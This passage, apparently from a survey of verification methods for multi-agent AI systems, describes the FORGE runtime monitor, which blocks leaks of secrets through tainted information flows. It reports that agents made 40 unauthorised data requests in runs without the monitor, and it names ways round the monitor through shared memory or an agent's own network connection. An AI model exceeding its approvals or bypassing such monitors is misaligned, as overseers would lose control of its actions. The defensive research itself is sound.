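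The explanation also fits other tasks less well. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the teams scored 3 to 17 points lower, but the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not statistically significant. In ten consulting tasks, a gap was clear mainly with Opus 4.1, and an independent ethics lead closed it. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

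VERDICT's agents also keep strictly to their own functions, but every requirement between two functions becomes an obligation for a particular agent, and the proof tool reports any obligations that remain open. In the sepsis team, by contrast, no programmer was responsible for checking that the modules worked safely together. A safety lead can do this check, but it is another unverified language model, so the evidence that it works is statistical.

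### Following information from agent to agent

Some team properties can be enforced exactly, even if no tool can judge the work. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a runtime monitor that records messages, tool calls and results from all the agents in one graph. An arrow joins two events if the first may have influenced the second. Before an agent acts, FORGE checks the action and everything that led to it against explicit rules, such as these:

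- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is confidential input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Block any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

Suppose two agents, A and B, are dealing with a supplier:

| Event | Depends on | Tainted? | Carries a secret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A reads a confidential price list | | No | Yes |
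| 2. A sends B a summary | 1 | No | Yes |
| 3. B reads the supplier's website | | Yes | No |
| 4. B tries to email the supplier | 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |

FORGE blocks the email. Checking B's record alone could not reliably do so, because the record would be identical if A had based the same summary on a public price list, and the email would then be harmless. Checking A alone doesn't help either, because A never contacts an outsider. Separate checks can work if A's messages carry correct secrecy labels, but then somebody has to verify the labelling.

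Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a team of five specialised agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Before requesting official drug-label data, an agent needed its supervisor's approval, and approval did not carry over from earlier sessions. They ran each of three questions five times without FORGE and five times with it. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in the 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE, none went through, and the team still gave the correct answer in all 15 runs. Average running time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

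Tracking influence this broadly can block useful work, because FORGE treats a model's reply as dependent on everything in its history. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a strict information-flow policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6%, but it also reduced task completion from 83.7% to 33.2%. A policy that checked the source of each action's details kept completion at 62.5%, with 0.9% of attacks succeeding.

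The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. Shared memory is easy to miss, since one agent can write a secret there and another can read it without either sending a message. An agent that opens its own network connection could also bypass the monitor.

Shared data can cause failures even when every agent follows its instructions. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June at the user's request. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. Each agent acted correctly on the information it had, so checking them separately would reveal no fault.

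The coordinator can prevent this by checking, just before an agent's work takes effect, that the data the agent read hasn't changed. Khan proved that this method works in a model where the same input always produces the same reply. In tests with real language models, it added about 8% to the number of tokens on one workload, while locking the data during the work cost up to 2.3 times as much as no protection. But the check has to cover every operation. A version that skipped it when an agent wrote nothing to the shared data missed errors in 3% of cases on one workload.
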